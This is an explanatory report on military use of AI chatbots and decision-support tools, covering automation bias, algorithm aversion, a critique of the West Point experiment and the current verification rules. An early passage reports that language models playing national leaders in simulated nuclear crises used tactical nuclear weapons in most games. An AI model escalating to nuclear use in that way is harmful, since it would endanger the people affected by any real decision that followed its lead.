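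The researchers also gave the simulated players personalities, but describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. That is a serious problem for a staff that wants a chatbot to predict what a particular enemy general will do. It matters less if the staff only wants a list of possible enemy moves, because a person can cross out the silly ones.

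Those models are now old, but newer ones aren't obviously more cautious. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Payne had no human teams play the same crises, so this doesn't show that the models were more likely to use nuclear weapons than people would have been. Players also know that nobody dies in a wargame, and a model trained on a lot of fiction about nuclear crises may predict a bad ending. A staff shouldn't treat a model's choice in such a game as advice about a real crisis.

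### How widely to use them

People who favour wider use can point out that staff working without these tools often perform worse than defenders of that approach admit. In the later DASH experiment, fewer than half of the battle managers' options were sound. Robert Work drew on an analysis of civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to argue for machines that misidentify fewer targets. According to The Western Journal, the analysis attributed about half of the casualties it examined to misidentification. That evidence concerns target identification more than chatbots, but it suggests that keeping software out of a task can also lead to deaths.

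Strict limits can also lead people to use AI secretly. Burke mentions research by Anthropic in which many workers hid their use of AI from colleagues. A reviewer who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a report won't know to look for the errors that chatbots make. If a command allows the tool and requires people to disclose its use, the reviewer has a chance of catching those errors.

The CIA's Osiris shows how an agency can offer a chatbot widely and still limit the damage. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it to write annotated summaries, and that it ran only on unclassified material that was publicly or commercially available. Analysts could therefore trace a note back to a source that anyone was allowed to open. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's technology chief, suggested treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend" who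 can offer insight but is likely to make things up. Today's models are somewhat more reliable than that, but the advice is still useful.

The argument for restricting a tool is strongest where nobody can find out whether it is good enough. A unit can find this out for award citations by running a chatbot on 300 old ones and comparing the results with the soldiers' records. If the unit finds no serious errors, and future awards resemble the old ones, it can be about 95% confident that the chatbot's rate of serious errors is below 1%, which is ample assurance for a citation.

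The limit for the invented intelligence report was one uncaught error in 5,000 cases. To show with the same confidence that it meets this limit, a command would have to follow about 15,000 reports through its whole process, including the checks, and find no serious error that the checks had missed. Few commands write that many reports on suspicious ships, and the model would probably change before the test was finished. Until someone has better evidence, the analyst can still use a chatbot to find the right page of the manifest, but should read the page before telling anyone what the ship is carrying.

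## Relying on a machine too much or too little

The analyst who reported nuclear parts on a Chinese ship accepted a wrong answer from a machine. An analyst who ignores a correct warning makes the opposite mistake, which attracts less attention because people may never learn that the warning was right. Psychologists have studied both mistakes for decades, mostly in pilots, doctors and students. Researchers have only recently tested military personnel, and their results don't fit the common fear that soldiers will believe whatever a computer tells them.

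### Four outcomes

A machine's advice is either right or wrong, and a person either follows it or rejects it.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Kahn and colleagues used these four labels to score an experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Strictly, automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting advice when the machine is accurate enough to follow. One case isn't enough to show either, because someone who follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100 may just be unlucky when it is wrong. It looks more like bias if the person keeps following the tool after it has started to fail.

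Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the analyst did with the ship. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a detector misses a lorry under a camouflage net, and an analyst who would have found it by searching the picture doesn't search. The table doesn't include this error because there was no advice to follow or reject.

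People risk errors of omission whenever they rely on a language model's summary. The colonel who approved the strike on the militia commander's house made such an error, because the summary left out the families downstairs and the colonel didn't ask about civilians.

More accurate tools can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because people who check a very good tool nearly always find that the check was unnecessary.

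A more accurate tool can be the better choice even if its reviewers are less alert. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 images and gets 90% right, and an alert reviewer misses a fifth of its 100 errors, so 20 get through. A better tool gets 99% right, and its bored reviewer misses 70% of its ten errors, so only seven get through. But boredom becomes more dangerous when conditions change. If the better tool is used on unfamiliar terrain and its accuracy falls to 90%, a reviewer who is still bored will let 70 errors through.

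### What calibrated reliance means

Calibrated reliance is following a machine's advice to the degree that its accuracy on the task warrants. Rejecting advice improves a person's accuracy only if they have some reason to think that a particular answer is wrong. For example, if a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a person who follows all its advice will also be right 90% of the time. Someone who misreads calibrated reliance as accepting only 90% of the advice, and reverses a random tenth of the answers, will be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

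When a person and a tool disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If their errors are independent,

chance that the tool is right = t(1 − p) ÷ [t(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

where t is how often the tool is right and p is how often the person is right. Someone who is right 77% of the time and disagrees with a 90% tool should usually give way, because the tool has a 73% chance of being right. If the tool is right only half the time, its chance falls to 23% and the person should stand firm. In other words, the better judge of the two should win. But averages can mislead here, because a person who is right 77% of the time overall may be almost certain about a clear photograph.

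A reviewer can also believe a tool's estimate and still refuse to act on it. A 73% chance that a building is an arms store leaves a 27% chance that it is something else, which most commanders would find far too high for a strike. Refusing would be sensible given the harm an error could do, and should not be mistaken for algorithm aversion.

A unit could measure its reliance on an AI tool by adding cases with known answers to reviewers' normal work. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the wrong recommendations as well as 95% of the right ones isn't really checking them, since a careful reviewer would accept far fewer of the wrong ones, perhaps 20%. However, Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users. A former senior military official who had helped deploy AI in combat suggested that the pace and urgency of deployment might explain the lack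 of such measures.

### Asking a machine to prove a suspicion

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to discount evidence against it. It can occur without a computer, and an essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the run-up to the Iraq War as its example. It differs from automation bias because the person holds the belief before the machine has produced anything.

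Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, has described how relying on a machine too much and relying on it too little can become hard to tell apart. CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023) introduced him as the command's first adviser on AI. His example appears in a Persian article, the Young Journalists Club's *Centcom's warning shows the danger of AI*. A service member suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected to military activity. Instead of testing the idea, he asks an AI system to find evidence for it. Within seconds the system could return 15,000 items that seem to confirm it, and the house could still be entirely the wrong target.

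The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state outlet, credits the article to another Iranian agency, Fars. Both have an interest in making American targeting look careless, and Moore's wording may have changed in translation. But the example doesn't depend on who reports it, because anyone can follow the reasoning.

Even if every item the system in Moore's example finds is accurate, and it has done what the user asked, the number of supporting items means little by itself. As with the nuclear cargo, evidence raises the odds of a suspicion only if it turns up more often when the suspicion is true than when it is false. If the same search would find thousands of suspicious details about any house on the street, finding them for this house doesn't change the odds.

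The user could run the same search on five neighbouring houses. If each one produces about 15,000 items, the results are typical of the street and provide almost no information about the house in question. The user should also check how many of the items come from one source, since ten thousand of them might be frames from a single camera that recorded the same parked pickup all day. Asking for evidence against the suspicion might also turn up an innocent explanation, such as that the pickup belongs to a plumber.

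Telling this user how accurate the system is wouldn't help much, because the system may have been accurate. That information is more useful to a colleague who receives the finished file, who had no suspicion of the house but may be impressed that a machine found 15,000 reasons to suspect it. If so, the user's confirmation bias has led to automation bias in the colleague. The Small Wars Journal essay recommends that engineers build AI that challenges its users instead of complying with them. This could help, though people would soon ignore a tool that challenged everything.

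### The Vincennes and the machine that was right

The best-known military case of people disregarding a correct machine is the USS Vincennes in 1988. Its crew reported an Iranian airliner as a descending fighter, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, while the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting the system's output under extreme stress, and use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

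The Navy's investigation described something less deliberate than "rejecting", which suggests that someone read the output and disbelieved it. An operator briefly picked up a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, and some of the crew became convinced they faced an F-14. They then misread or misreported later information in ways that fitted an attack. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", which is very close to confirmation bias.

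The design of the equipment made this mistake easier. To see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to compare one altitude reading with the next, and a tired or frightened person can get that wrong without distrusting the computer at all. The Vincennes case is therefore good evidence that disregarding accurate data can kill people, but much weaker evidence that the crew was averse to algorithms. An instructor who used it to teach students to trust the machine would miss the more useful lesson, which is to have someone read the altitude again. That teaching would also conflict with the experience of the Patriot missile crews who trusted false identifications in 2003.

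### How reliance varies with knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested whether people who know more about AI make fewer of these mistakes, as they should if ignorance is the cause. The 9,000 participants were adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and urban adults in China and Russia. They decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

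People with the least AI background were slightly averse to relying on the algorithm. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most background. The researchers compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate their ability.

This result raises the possibility that a one-hour introduction to AI could make people rely on the tools more without making them better at spotting errors. But the study compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through a course, and people who seek out AI may differ from others in many ways besides knowledge.

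The study also used a modest definition of "knowledge". The researchers based 40% of their index on experience, such as programming or using a translation website, and 40% on familiarity, such as having heard about AI in the news. The remaining 20% came from a two-question quiz. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions correctly, so the study can't show much about how experts behave.

### The West Point experiment

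In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus of 0.1% of the course's marks. The comparison group was 702 people from the nine-country study who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Each participant learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then classified ten test aircraft, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured. In most trials, a supposed team member gave advice after the participant's first answer, and the participant could keep or change that answer. In the others, the participant received no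 advice and the first answer stood.

The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for such conditions or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right or wrong.

The researchers measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using only the easier trials with an AI adviser, because participants could check the advice in those trials against the guide.

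| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 trials (3.9%) | 143 trials (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 trials (44.4%) | 718 trials (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The small difference in how often the two groups rejected correct advice could easily be due to chance.

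#### Why the rates differ

The two rates at which cadets followed wrong advice, 3.9% and 8.3%, have different denominators. The 3.9% is a share of all 516 trials, including those in which the advice was right. The 8.3% comes from a statistical model that covers only trials with wrong advice. Since the advice was wrong in about half the trials, counting only those roughly doubles the rate, from 3.9% to 7.8% for cadets and from 9.0% to 18.0% for civilians. The model also adjusts for age, sex and several other differences, which probably accounts for most of the remaining gap.

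The modelled rates are the right measure of how often cadets follow the machine when it is wrong. The lower rates also depend on how often the machine errs. If cadets used a tool that was wrong 2% of the time and still followed 8.3% of its wrong advice, they would follow wrong advice in about 0.17% of all trials.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. Doubling 44.4% in the same way would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90% of the right advice, which is hard to believe. This seems to be because the researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it. Someone who had already given the right answer and kept it after receiving advice that agreed would therefore count as rejecting the advice.

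Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would have avoided this. But their table seems to include cases in which the AI agreed, too. The 702 civilians did five easier trials each, or 3,510 in total, and had AI advice in about 45% of them. That makes about 1,580 trials, almost exactly the number in the table. If the researchers had counted only disagreements, the number should have been far lower.

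Many of the 229 "rejections" by cadets were therefore probably cases of agreement. This undermines the paper's claims that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias and that cadets were as averse as civilians. The researchers acknowledge part of the problem, saying that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A fairer measure would count how many people with a wrong first answer refused to change it after getting correct advice.

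### Whether education explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their training in decision-making and AI, though they say they can't prove it. Some of the results fit this explanation. About 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original 9,000 people. The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

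The cadets also responded to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which is the right thing for an officer to ask about a tool. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had had extensive testing and in 4.6% when it hadn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. For the civilians, testing made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%).

But nobody tested a group of untrained cadets. West Point chooses its students from many applicants, and those it admits may have been careful decision-makers before they arrived. The 44.6% who answered the survey may also have been more diligent than those who didn't. The civilian sample came from nine countries, so most of the civilians were probably not American, and the comparison mixes differences in nationality with differences in education.

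Knowledge of AI is a particularly doubtful explanation for the cadets' advantage. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the statistical model adjusted for each person's AI background. If lessons about AI had produced the gap, this adjustment should have removed some of it. People with more AI background also weren't detectably less likely to follow wrong advice. Other parts of military training could still be responsible, but so could selection.

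The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians answered in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying aircraft doesn't require knowledge of technology and because the average person still knows little about AI. They add that training is the most important difference between the groups, but this assumes what the comparison is supposed to test.

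The most important difference may be that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The advice in the test was right about half the time. By the formula given earlier, a cadet who was right 77% of the time and disagreed with the advice should have kept the first answer, because switching would have cut the chance of being right to 23%. For a civilian who was right 52% of the time, switching would have cut it only to 48%. The civilians may have followed the AI more because they had little reason to trust their own answers.

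The online participants may also have been paying less attention than the cadets, who had more reason to concentrate because their own course director had invited them. Someone who clicks at random in an online survey will get about half the aircraft right and will often change a correct answer, and some of those changes will count as automation bias.

The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But a score from five aircraft is a crude measure of skill. Someone who gets 77% right in the long run has about a one in three chance of scoring 60% or less on five aircraft. Adjusting for that score can therefore remove only part of the effect of real skill.

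Ignoring the adviser also helped people in this experiment, because the advice was no better than a coin toss. Across all the advice, from AI and humans, the cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials and the civilians in 11.6%. (The paper's descriptive tables give 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar.) With a tool that was right 95% of the time, changing their answers so rarely would have made the cadets do worse. The advice was equally accurate whatever the participants heard about the adviser's testing, so the experiment can't show whether the cadets could have recognised a better tool from its results.

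This task is very different from using a chatbot. The adviser gave a single word, "friendly" or "enemy", about a picture that the participant had just seen and could check. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, Thorne describes an experiment in which non-specialists couldn't tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise. A cadet who can compare a tail with a drawing may do no better than those non-specialists at judging a chatbot's fluent answer about nuclear export rules.

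So the gap between these cadets and civilians is probably real, but education is only one of several plausible reasons for it. To learn whether its own course worked, a school would have to compare people who took it with similar people who did not.

### Officers and serving soldiers

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has studied attitudes to AI within the US military. In 2024 he and Robert Sparrow published work on what cadets, who have not yet commanded anyone, thought about AI in future war. In 2025 he published a conjoint experiment, a kind of survey in which people judge imaginary options. The features of these options vary at random so that the researcher can work out which ones affect people's trust. Kahn and colleagues summarise this research as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how to use and oversee it.

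These surveys record what people say they would trust, which may differ from how they act on duty. An officer who sincerely favours careful oversight may still approve a recommendation within seconds when tired and facing a long queue of others.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to observing behaviour. Its researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision support system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and encouraged people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

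This is probably the most relevant experiment so far, because its participants were military personnel and their task was close to a real one. Its results also make it harder to assume that soldiers naturally defer to machines. A reader of Schneier's blog contrasted them with reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, and wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching.

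They may well do so, but both findings could be accurate. Someone in an experiment considers a few strikes, with no commander waiting and no quota. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) separates two effects of decision support: it shapes how people respond to a recommendation, and it increases the number and speed of attacks. An experiment that shows people one strike at a time can capture the first effect but provides little evidence of how a reviewer judges the three-hundredth strike of the day.

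According to another reader of Schneier's blog, who cited the paper's figures, the experiments compared AI recommendations with those of human analysts, and participants' preference for the analysts shrank when participants could see the data behind the AI's advice. That preference is algorithm aversion only if the AI was at least as accurate as the analysts. If participants had no way to know how accurate the AI was, their caution about a strike that could kill many civilians seems reasonable.

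For the same reason, the finding that explanations made people more willing to follow the AI isn't necessarily good news. Explanations would help if they led people to accept more of its right recommendations without accepting more of its wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs push users to verify an answer independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust. For example, a reviewer can check a recommendation against the source photograph if the screen shows it, whereas a line such as "three indicators support this target" may only make the recommendation more persuasive.

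People may also ignore a machine without forming any view of its reliability. In research published by the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers observed participants making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. They noted that most work in the field assumes people will give some consideration to an AI tool's data, but their findings suggested that this may not always be true. A participant who never looks at the screen may make the same decision as one who looks and disbelieves it, but moving the screen may be enough to solve the first problem.

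### Over-reliance in real operations

The experiments more often find too little trust in machines, while the incidents that reach the news mostly involve too much. This is partly because too much trust is easier to discover. If aircraft are launched because of a false report, someone eventually investigates, but if an analyst ignores a correct warning, nobody may find out unless someone later goes through the records.

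The word "over-reliance" also covers different failures. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that officials partly blame over-reliance for the Minab school strike. They could mean that a reviewer saw the system's label and stopped looking, or that a command had cut the number of reviewers because it expected the system to do their work.

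Training might help with the reviewer, but the command's decision is a different problem. Kahn and colleagues point out that the organisation is at fault if its procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows those procedures may have good judgement about the machine but no authority to act on that judgement.

Participants in the experiments also knew when advice came from an AI. The planners who prepared to intercept the Chinese ship may not have known that their report came from one, in which case even a planner who distrusted every algorithm would have had no reason to distrust it more than any other report.

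## What doctrine and written rules say

It is hard to tell whether the analyst in the Chinese ship case had a duty to disclose the chatbot's part in the report, because that duty may depend on which service the analyst belonged to.

American rules on chatbots come from several levels of authority. The president can bind every department, the defence secretary binds the Pentagon and the armed services, and each service and local command adds its own guidance. In July 2026, the National Guard Bureau told its public affairs staff that they may use AI in their work. According to NGAUS's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs*, the bureau's memo supplements guidance from the Department of War, the Army and the Air Force. A sergeant who wants to use a chatbot to help with a press release may therefore need to read four sets of guidance.

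### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) on 9 January, a month after GenAI.mil opened. The six-page memo contains many direct orders, some with deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

Its main theme is speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He ordered a new monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. That power appears to cover most of the American rules in this section, since hardly any of them are statutes. But the board is unlikely to waive a marine's duty to check a memo, because its purpose is to clear obstacles to fielding new technology.

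The strategy also calls for giving the department's three million people access to leading AI models at all classification levels. Under the strategy, exercises that make no meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

The strategy has much less on training. It gave each part of the department 60 days to submit plans for AI hiring and "talent development", but the surrounding text is about attracting technical specialists. It set no deadline for teaching ordinary users when to distrust a chatbot. The department does offer courses on GenAI.mil, but a commander can skip them without disobeying the strategy, whereas being slow to adopt the tools may violate it.

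The Department of War also plans to measure success by how quickly it deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on these measures. A staff that checks every source will look slower than one that checks none. The measure of mission effect could correct for this if it counted mistakes, but the strategy leaves the Pentagon's AI office to decide what that measure includes.

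Five months later, the White House memorandum on national security AI partly filled the gap in training. It gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to develop and implement a curriculum. The curriculum must cover the capabilities and limitations of current AI and teach people to use it in line with "applicable guidance". It is for "relevant personnel", a term the memorandum does not define, so the course could reach a few thousand specialists or everyone with a GenAI.mil account.

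The same memorandum rescinded its Biden-era predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and its attached guidance, which had included training for operators and precautions against automation bias. The new memorandum doesn't mention automation bias, although a lesson on AI's limitations could easily include it. A replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September.

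A curriculum that teaches people to follow the guidance depends heavily on how specific the guidance is.

### The Marine Corps message

The most direct service rule on GenAI.mil is the Marine Corps message of January 2026. It allows marines, civilian employees and contractors to use the platform on government equipment for controlled unclassified information, subject to the bans on personal, health and classified data described earlier. It warns that the tools' answers can vary and may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Users are responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying any output" before using it for official purposes, and they are accountable for any product that results.

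Smith (2026), in *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*, summarised this as a duty to "independently verify" results, but the word "independently" isn't in the message. The word matters because a marine who asks the chatbot to double-check its own answer could claim to have verified it as the message requires, but could hardly claim to have done so independently. Smith's version is the better rule, and an instructor could reasonably teach it, but it is a journalist's paraphrase of the order.

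The message, which is what most marines will read, doesn't tell them to disclose that they used AI. The disclosure rule is in guidance that the Marine Corps (2024) issued in December of that year, which marines can find only by following the message's references to an earlier message. The guidance makes users responsible for labelling any document that AI helped to create. This duty probably still applies. Smith reports that the January message superseded the service's previous directive on generative AI, but it replaces only an October 2024 notice about which chatbots were available, and it cites the December guidance as the standard for verification.

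The January message relies partly on the Navy Department's September 2023 guidance on generative AI, even though the December 2024 guidance lists that document as superseded. This may be a clerical error, but marines can find two official answers on whether the 2023 guidance still applies.

### The Army, Navy and Air Force

Much of the Marine Corps guidance closely follows the Department of the Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024). Both texts advise users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" and discourage commanders from banning the tools. They also require developers to make sure that users can tell when a system relies on generative AI and can accept or reject its output.

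The Department of the Army says users are "not inherently responsible" for what an AI tool produces, but they are responsible for the products and decisions they make with its help. For example, if a chatbot invents a regulation, the soldier who receives the answer has done nothing wrong, but becomes responsible after putting the regulation in a memo.

| | Checking the output | Disclosing AI use | Who answers for the product |
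|---|---|---|---|
| Army memo, June 2024 | Users should distrust and verify | Users should label documents | The user |
| Marine Corps guidance, December 2024 | Users should distrust and verify | Users are responsible for labelling | The user |
| Marine Corps message, January 2026 | Users are responsible for verifying | Only by reference to the 2024 guidance | The user |

In American military rules, "should" normally marks a recommendation and "must" or "shall" marks an order. The 2026 message requires checking, which the two older texts only recommended. In August 2025 the Army issued a second memo, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management*, to stress that the laws on records, privacy and freedom of information also apply to AI products.

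The Navy began more cautiously. Its September 2023 guidance advised against operational use of commercial language models until the department had approved security controls for them. Little more than two years later, the Navy was requiring its people to use GenAI.mil for this kind of work. That is a big change, but it is consistent with the earlier guidance because the new platform has the approvals that public chatbots lacked. The Air Force also has its own guidance, according to the National Guard memo, but its best-known public text on AI is doctrine and doesn't set rules for users.

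### Verifying without a method

An instruction to verify can mean at least three things. The user could reread the answer to see whether it sounds right, which takes a minute and catches very few errors, or ask the chatbot for its sources and confirm that they exist. The most demanding check is to open each source and find the passage that supports the claim. The Army and Marine Corps texts don't specify which check they require, and none of them ties the amount of checking to the harm an error could do.

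Semper Admin's *Practical AI Use for Marines*, a guide on an administrative portal, quotes the January message and offers a method, telling marines to check every fact, number and citation against authoritative sources. This is sound advice for a short document, but checking a summary with 20 factual statements at three minutes each would take an hour, which may be longer than writing the summary by hand. A marine with a deadline will probably check a few statements and skip the rest, and the guide doesn't suggest which ones matter most.

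The list would also miss omissions, such as the two families left out of the summary about the militia commander's house. To catch those, a rule would have to require the user to go back to the original reports.

A better rule isn't especially hard to write if it covers one kind of document at a time. A rule for award citations could require the sergeant to compare the dates and places with the soldier's record. A rule for intelligence reports could require the analyst to attach the passage that supports the main claim and name the person who read it. The general rule is vague because one sentence has to cover both kinds of document.

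### Doctrine

Service messages set out what people may do with a tool. A staff would expect doctrine to explain how the tool fits into its work, including who checks a machine-written summary before it enters a target file.

The public manuals contain almost nothing about chatbots, mainly because the current editions on joint targeting (2018), joint planning (2020) and joint intelligence (2022) all came out before ChatGPT. Civilian teachers and allied officers without access to the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 have to rely on Bloomberg's description of it.

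The Air Force (2025) has published a short work on the subject, Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*. Forces use doctrine notes for subjects too new or unsettled for a full manual. In June 2026, the note was still dated 8 April 2025 on the service's website, eight months before GenAI.mil opened.

Old manuals can still guide the use of AI tools. The intelligence community's analytic standards, which set the official scale for "likely" and "very likely", also require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. An analyst who applied that standard to a chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo would have had to look for a source behind it. The standard works because it describes what a good report contains, whatever tool the analyst used to write it.

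### Britain, NATO and Canada

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. As a Joint Service Publication (JSP), it applies across the ministry and all three services, and its first part is a mandatory directive. It requires the main organisations within defence to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. It also puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs.

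The British approach puts more of the responsibility on those who buy, build and field a system, while the American service memos put much of it on the user. The British approach makes sense for a targeting program, whose makers can test it on the one job it does. It works less well for a general chatbot, because no project team can test every question a user might ask. A directive that binds everyone can still be vague, and "appropriately understand" leaves almost as much to interpretation as "verify".

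NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. The principles include accountability, traceability and reliability. They are political commitments, and each country has to turn them into orders for its own forces. British, Canadian and American officers in a multinational headquarters can therefore be working on the same plan under the same principles but different rules about chatbots. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so they may also be using the same software.

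Canada's guidance deals most directly with when not to use a chatbot. The federal government's guide to generative AI, first issued in 2023, covers federal institutions, including the Department of National Defence. It advises officials to consider, before using a tool, whether they could recognise inaccurate content, and not to use the tool if they can't confirm the quality of the result. The American texts let users generate an answer first and check it afterwards, when the deadline is closer and it is harder to stop. However, the Canadian guide is written for the whole civil service and lacks the force of a military order.

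### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that they should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration explicitly covers decision support as well as weapons, so it can apply to a chatbot that summarises reports for a planner.

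By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the 2023 declaration. It isn't legally binding and no inspectors check compliance, so a state that neglects training breaks only a promise. The United States has since become less enthusiastic about such texts. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a new declaration, but the United States and China did not. The United States didn't withdraw its support for the 2023 declaration by refusing to sign the new one, but its refusal is a reason to expect little diplomatic pressure on states that ignore the earlier text.

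The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the participating governments agreed on a report that calls for "appropriate training and instructions for human operators". They decide by consensus, so a single government can block stronger wording. The mandate for the talks runs until the end of 2026, when the treaty's members are due to consider the results at a review conference.

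If the talks produced a treaty, its training duty would bind states, unlike the declaration. But the duty would cover only people who operate autonomous weapons. The analyst with the chatbot would still depend on the declaration and on any rules from their own country.

### "No single set of guidelines"

After the ship incident, analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the US military and intelligence agencies use AI, The Indian Express reported. Organisations use different systems with different safeguards. One source said there was little clear guidance on preventing AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or the military's own troops.

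Which AI rules apply can depend on a person's service and on the tool. If a soldier and a marine work in the same joint special operations headquarters, the Marine Corps message explicitly covers the marine, but it isn't clear that the soldier has to follow the Army memo there. The memo lists the Army's headquarters, its commands, the Army National Guard and the Army Reserve, but not joint commands. *United States Marines Corps Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence Workshop* cites interim guidance from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that may cover both of them. The guidance's title limits it to publicly available tools on government systems, so it might not apply to a classified government chatbot.

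Analysts had been told to check their work. CNN's sources were talking about the use of AI in general, and the service texts agree with each other on verification. Intelligence analysts also had professional standards for sourcing long before they had chatbots. But the texts share no common definition of what counts as having checked. An officer in Florida who receives a report from Hawaii can't tell whether "verified" means that someone opened the manifest or just read the page twice.

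The source's claim about targeting is harder to judge, since much of the relevant guidance, including the new targeting doctrine, isn't public.

### The office responsible for responsible AI

The Pentagon already has an office that could write a common standard, the Responsible AI Division. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that the division had three employees in February. That is about one for every million members of the workforce that GenAI.mil serves. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the division's seven vacant posts during a restructuring.

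Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. The working council through which the division coordinates with the rest of the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four defence organisations told the GAO that they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

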